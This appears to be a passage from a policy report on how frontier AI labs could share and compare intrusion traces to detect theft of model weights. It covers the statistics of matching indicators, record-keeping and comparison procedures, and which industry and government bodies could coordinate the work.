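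Differences count too. If Cedar's program had posed as something else, the chance that one actor was behind both incidents would have fallen from 5% to 2.1%. With two matches and three mismatches, all independent and of the same strength, the chance is about 60%. Mismatches are easy to forget because people write up what two incidents have in common.

### Ten million pairs of alerts

The 5% starting point assumes that somebody has already picked out two incidents worth comparing. A search through all the labs' alerts starts from much worse odds. Five labs form ten pairs, and if each lab has 1,000 alerts, each pair of labs has a million pairs of alerts to compare, or 10 million in all. A feature that matches by chance in 0.1% of them produces 10,000 false leads. At half an hour each, checking them would take one analyst nearly three years.

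Now suppose one attacker got into two of the labs and set off five alerts at each. That gives 25 true pairs, about 15 of which share the feature. Roughly one lead in 670 is then real.

The best remedy is to compare fewer alerts. If each lab submits only the 20 alerts that its own staff could not explain, there are 4,000 pairs and about four false leads. If two of the attacker's alerts at each lab are among those 20, there are also two or three real leads, and a second independent feature will usually separate them from the false ones. However, this method misses an intruder whose alerts looked ordinary, because the labs never submit those alerts. Another way to compare fewer alerts is to start from a confirmed intrusion at one lab and search 1,000 alerts at each of the other four for its traces, which also gives about four false leads.

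The surrounding targets make the problem worse, although they contributed most of the useful traces in the estimate. If 200 of them had ten alerts each, comparing those with the labs' alerts would add another 10 million pairs and therefore another 10,000 false leads.

Two labs can find matching evidence that has nothing to do with an attacker. If both buy the same security product, one bad rule in it may cause both to raise an alert about the same harmless domain. Matching evidence can also come from a single actor who is innocent. A company that both labs hire to test their defences will leave identical traces at each, and so will researchers who scan the whole internet. Labs should therefore swap lists of their authorised testers before they swap anything else.

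### Why a coincidence is harder to rule out among five labs

Suppose any organisation has a 3% chance of showing a particular feature by coincidence. An investigator with one confirmed victim and 29 other organisations to check would expect about one chance match. If she finds ten, the odds against that happening by chance are more than 100 million to one. If she has only four other labs to check, the chance of at least one coincidental match is 11.5%, and a real attacker may also produce only one match. She cannot wait for a third and fourth victim to settle the matter, because there may not be any.

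Having so few victims also makes the 3% uncertain. If the labs have compared 30 pairs of incidents that they know to be unrelated and found that one pair shared the disguise, their best estimate is about 3%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. The chance that Birch and Cedar had the same intruder is 97% at the low end of that range and 16% at the high end. To narrow the range, the labs need a security firm or agency that has thousands of unrelated incidents on file and can look up how common the disguise is.

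### How seldom exact traces match

Even when two organisations watch the same attacker, their indicators seldom coincide. *A different cup of TI?*, by Bouwman and colleagues, compared two sellers using 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. The sellers had their own names for the attackers, so the researchers matched the names using a list that Florian Roth maintains, and could assign about 30% of the indicators to an attacker on it. The table breaks down the small overlap reported earlier between the sellers' indicators for the 22 attackers that both followed.

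| Type of indicator | Average share that both sellers had |
|---|---|
| IP addresses | 2.8% |
| Domains | 4.0% |
| File hashes | 2.5% |

A handful of attackers accounted for most of the overlap. The highest overlap for any one attacker was 21.0%, for IP addresses. Across everything the two sellers published for all attackers over five months of 2018, 13.0% of the first seller's indicators also appeared in the second's collection, but only 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. The estimate of a month-long delay between the sellers is rough because it is based on only 44 shared indicators.

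Given this result, failing to find an exact match between two labs' incidents is very weak evidence that the attackers were different. Suppose 3% of same-actor pairs share an exact indicator, against 0.01% of unrelated pairs. A match would raise the probability of a shared attacker from the 5% starting point to 94%, while the lack of one would lower it only to 4.9%. The 3% is a rough proxy, since the study compared two companies' collections and not pairs of incidents, but a match would still change the probability far more than the lack of one if the figure were several times higher.

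The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who use paid threat intelligence, and found that gaps in coverage bothered them less than wasted analyst time. One manager described phoning customers at two in the morning about critical alerts that turned out to be false. That preference suits everyday defence better than a search for stolen weights, where one missed match could do far more harm than a few hundred wasted hours. Another interviewee, at an oil and gas company, often heard of threats from other companies in the sector before the paid sellers reported them. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it is encouraging for labs that want to exchange traces directly.

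### The procedure, and how each step fails

Matching incidents depends on what each lab records. For each incident, a lab should save a copy of the intruder's program as well as its hash, the addresses and domains with exact times, the accounts involved and the order of the intruder's actions. It should do the same for failed approaches, such as a blocked email, a rejected login or a poisoned package that never ran. If an attacker tries five labs and gets into one, the other four have only failed approaches to contribute. OpenAI's filters stopped SweetSpecter's emails to corporate accounts, but those emails still matched earlier attacks on other victims.

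The lab then has to keep these records long enough to still have them when a warning arrives. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for 393 days on average, NXP learned of its intruder after about two years, and a warning can take another month or two to arrive. Keeping sign-ins, domain lookups, totals of outgoing data and the log of who opened the weight files for three years would cover these delays with some margin. Records of content, such as prompts and answers, take up more space and raise privacy problems, so a lab may have to delete them sooner.

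Analysts should first compare rare, exact traces, such as an encryption key, an account name, or the hash of a program that nobody else uses, because these are easy to check and seldom match by accident. They should then compare servers used in both incidents at around the same time, followed by similarities in code. Habits should come last because analysts have to interpret them and many are common. If 60% of same-actor pairs and 40% of unrelated pairs share a habit, finding it in both incidents raises the probability that the same actor was responsible from the 5% starting point to only 7.3%.

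A third party should probably compare the records, because each lab would rather not show its failures to a rival. For exact traces such as addresses and hashes, each lab can scramble its records with the same secret key, and the third party can look for identical results without knowing what they stand for. The key is necessary because there are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type (IPv4), and without a key anyone could scramble them all and find which address produced each result. A trusted person has to read the descriptions of attackers' habits, because two analysts will seldom describe the same habit in identical words.

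The comparer should report a match to a named analyst at each lab who has the authority to search. The message should include the trace, the dates, how sure the comparer is, and what the other victim saw the intruder do. Omitting the victim's name protects it less than usual, because the other labs can often guess which of them it was. The labs should finish searching before anyone publishes the trace. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, by Bouwman and colleagues, notes that US officials defend publication partly because it forces attackers to develop new infrastructure and tools, which a lab doesn't want while it is still searching.

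If Birch finds the intruder, its staff should copy the affected machines and their logs before they remove anything. They should then list every account the intruder controlled and check which weight files those accounts opened, including backups and copies at cloud providers. Next, they should total the data sent to each destination over the whole period. A two-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold is 125 gigabytes. Spread over 90 days, that is 1.4 gigabytes a day, which would be hard to notice in a busy server's daily traffic, but a total of 125 gigabytes to one unfamiliar address should stand out. Large temporary files and hours of unexplained computing may show where somebody compressed the weights. The lab can also recompute any stored answers from those weeks to look for hidden data.

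| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Filters delete blocked messages before anyone saves them | The lab's record contains no failed approaches, although the filter stops thousands a month |
| Keep | Logs expire before the warning arrives | The search finds nothing, but it covers fewer months than the warning does |
| Compare | Analysts begin with common habits | They dismiss nearly every lead and start to skip new ones |
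| Choose who compares | The comparer sees only AI labs | Security firms with clients in many industries keep finding the matches first |
| Send the hit back | The message sits with lawyers or in a shared mailbox | Days pass between delivery and the first search |
| Check the weights | Staff remove the intruder's program and close the case | The incident file has no list of opened weight files and no total for outgoing data |

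Several of these failures can be mistaken for a clean network, because a broken comparison also produces no matches. Testers can distinguish the two with a drill. They could place a harmless program on a server at each of two labs, with different hashes but the same behavior, and see whether anyone connects them. They could also send a 125-gigabyte dummy file out of one lab over three months and see whether its staff can reconstruct the transfer afterwards.

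After the final check, the lab should report one of three results: the weights left the lab, the records show that they did not, or the records are not enough to tell. Companies often describe the third result as "no evidence" of theft, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that no theft occurred.

### Who could do the comparing in late 2026

No existing body clearly does all of this for the frontier labs. Four candidates could do some of it.

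| Candidate | Status | Covers intrusions at labs? | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members have shared information since signing an agreement in March 2025 | Yes, on paper | Unclear limits under antitrust and export-control law |
| AI-ISAC, a planned government-backed sharing centre | No timetable as of February 2026 | Probably, if it opens | Its dependence on a law that may lapse |
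| Gold Eagle, the coordination group of July 2026 | Launched | No, it handles flaws in software | Open questions about liability and confidentiality |
| Intelligence agencies | Active | Yes, where they happen to have access | Secrecy rules and limits on searching companies' systems |

The Forum, a non-profit supported by the industry, is the closest to what the labs need. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI (Meserole, 2026). The members include the three companies from which Anthropic rents its computing, so the Forum could in principle bring together labs and the cloud providers that see their sign-ins.

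Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' lawyers on what the members could share. The resulting agreement covers flaws in models, dangerous capabilities and threats. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats to include unauthorised access to models and gives cyber-threat indicators as an example, so a domain from a break-in at Birch should qualify.

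It is unclear whether any member has ever shared such a domain. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports successful sharing and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. None of these is a trace of an intruder, although members would be unlikely to publicize one. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies from outside, had found that the details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced in April 2026 that they would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese distillation. That should at least give the labs practice in comparing traces.

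Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing traces of intruders than to sharing evidence of distillation. FDD points to a 2014 statement in which the US competition authorities said cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law unless it involved sharing information that reveals prices or important business details. Evidence of distillation may include large amounts of customer data, whereas a file hash reveals neither prices nor plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators for security purposes. A full account of how an intruder moved through a training cluster is harder to share because it could reveal how the lab builds its models. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow, and on when information a company volunteers to the government could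 become public.

The 2015 Act may lapse, however. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, it was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only through 11 December 2026. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend it to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. Besides protecting companies that share, the Act covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If the Act lapsed, labs could still exchange indicators, but their lawyers would have good reason to slow them down.

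The Frontier Model Forum keeps voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, the formal notice that a company sends to an authority, and takes no part in mandatory reporting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum's slides for a government workshop, warns against arrangements in which sharing accidentally triggers a duty to report. A lab that fears this might hold back an unexplained alert until it is sure of the facts, and unexplained alerts are the ones most worth comparing. An accompanying Forum brief (2026) describes the field as in the early stages of building these mechanisms. The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers, which could bring in xAI.

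The AI-ISAC, which the Trump administration proposed in July 2025, would be an information sharing and analysis center, a hub through which companies in an industry exchange warnings. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating within the government and that there was no timeline (Cybersecurity Dive). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials didn't want to duplicate what companies had already set up. There seems to be no later official account of its progress in public. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI models, recommends a version in which frontier developers and national security agencies send each other threat intelligence. That would work better against weight theft than a hub for companies alone, because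 the agencies may know of attackers that no company has noticed.

CISA's role is uncertain. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that by November, public discussion of the White House's new AI task force had left the agency out. The task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Such standards could eventually cover intrusions at labs.

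CISA already compares incidents from different organisations. On 9 November it introduced a reporting form that describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques, so that staff can connect reports that look unrelated. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) states that reporting remains voluntary for private companies. A rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours was still under White House review, and its final text will determine who has to comply. A lab can use the form today, but many unrelated attackers use the same catalogued techniques, so a match on techniques alone would raise the 5% starting point only slightly.

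The AI and cybersecurity coordination group of July 2026 covers less than its name suggests. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share the software flaws that AI systems find. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* identifies the group as Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage. Gold Eagle checks reported flaws, removes duplicates and helps to get patches out. At its launch, the government had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the official promises were overblown,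 though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle could still help a lab indirectly. When Gold Eagle reports a flaw in software that Birch uses, Birch can search its old logs for anyone who exploited the flaw before the patch. If Birch finds someone, it has a confirmed intrusion, and the other labs can look for the same traces.

An intelligence agency with access to the thief's own network, as the Dutch had to Cozy Bear's, may not need evidence from a second victim, an advantage no group of companies can match. American agencies have also shown they will combine and publish evidence about several labs, as they did in September for the distillation campaigns.

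To protect its source, an agency might give Birch only a domain and a month. Birch can search for the domain, but it can't tell whether three other companies saw the same thing or whether the domain belongs to a tool with hundreds of users, so it can't work out how much a match would prove. The agency generally can't search Birch's servers itself without the company's consent or a legal order. Birch employees with security clearances could hear the rest, but they might be unable to tell the colleagues who run the servers why the search is urgent.
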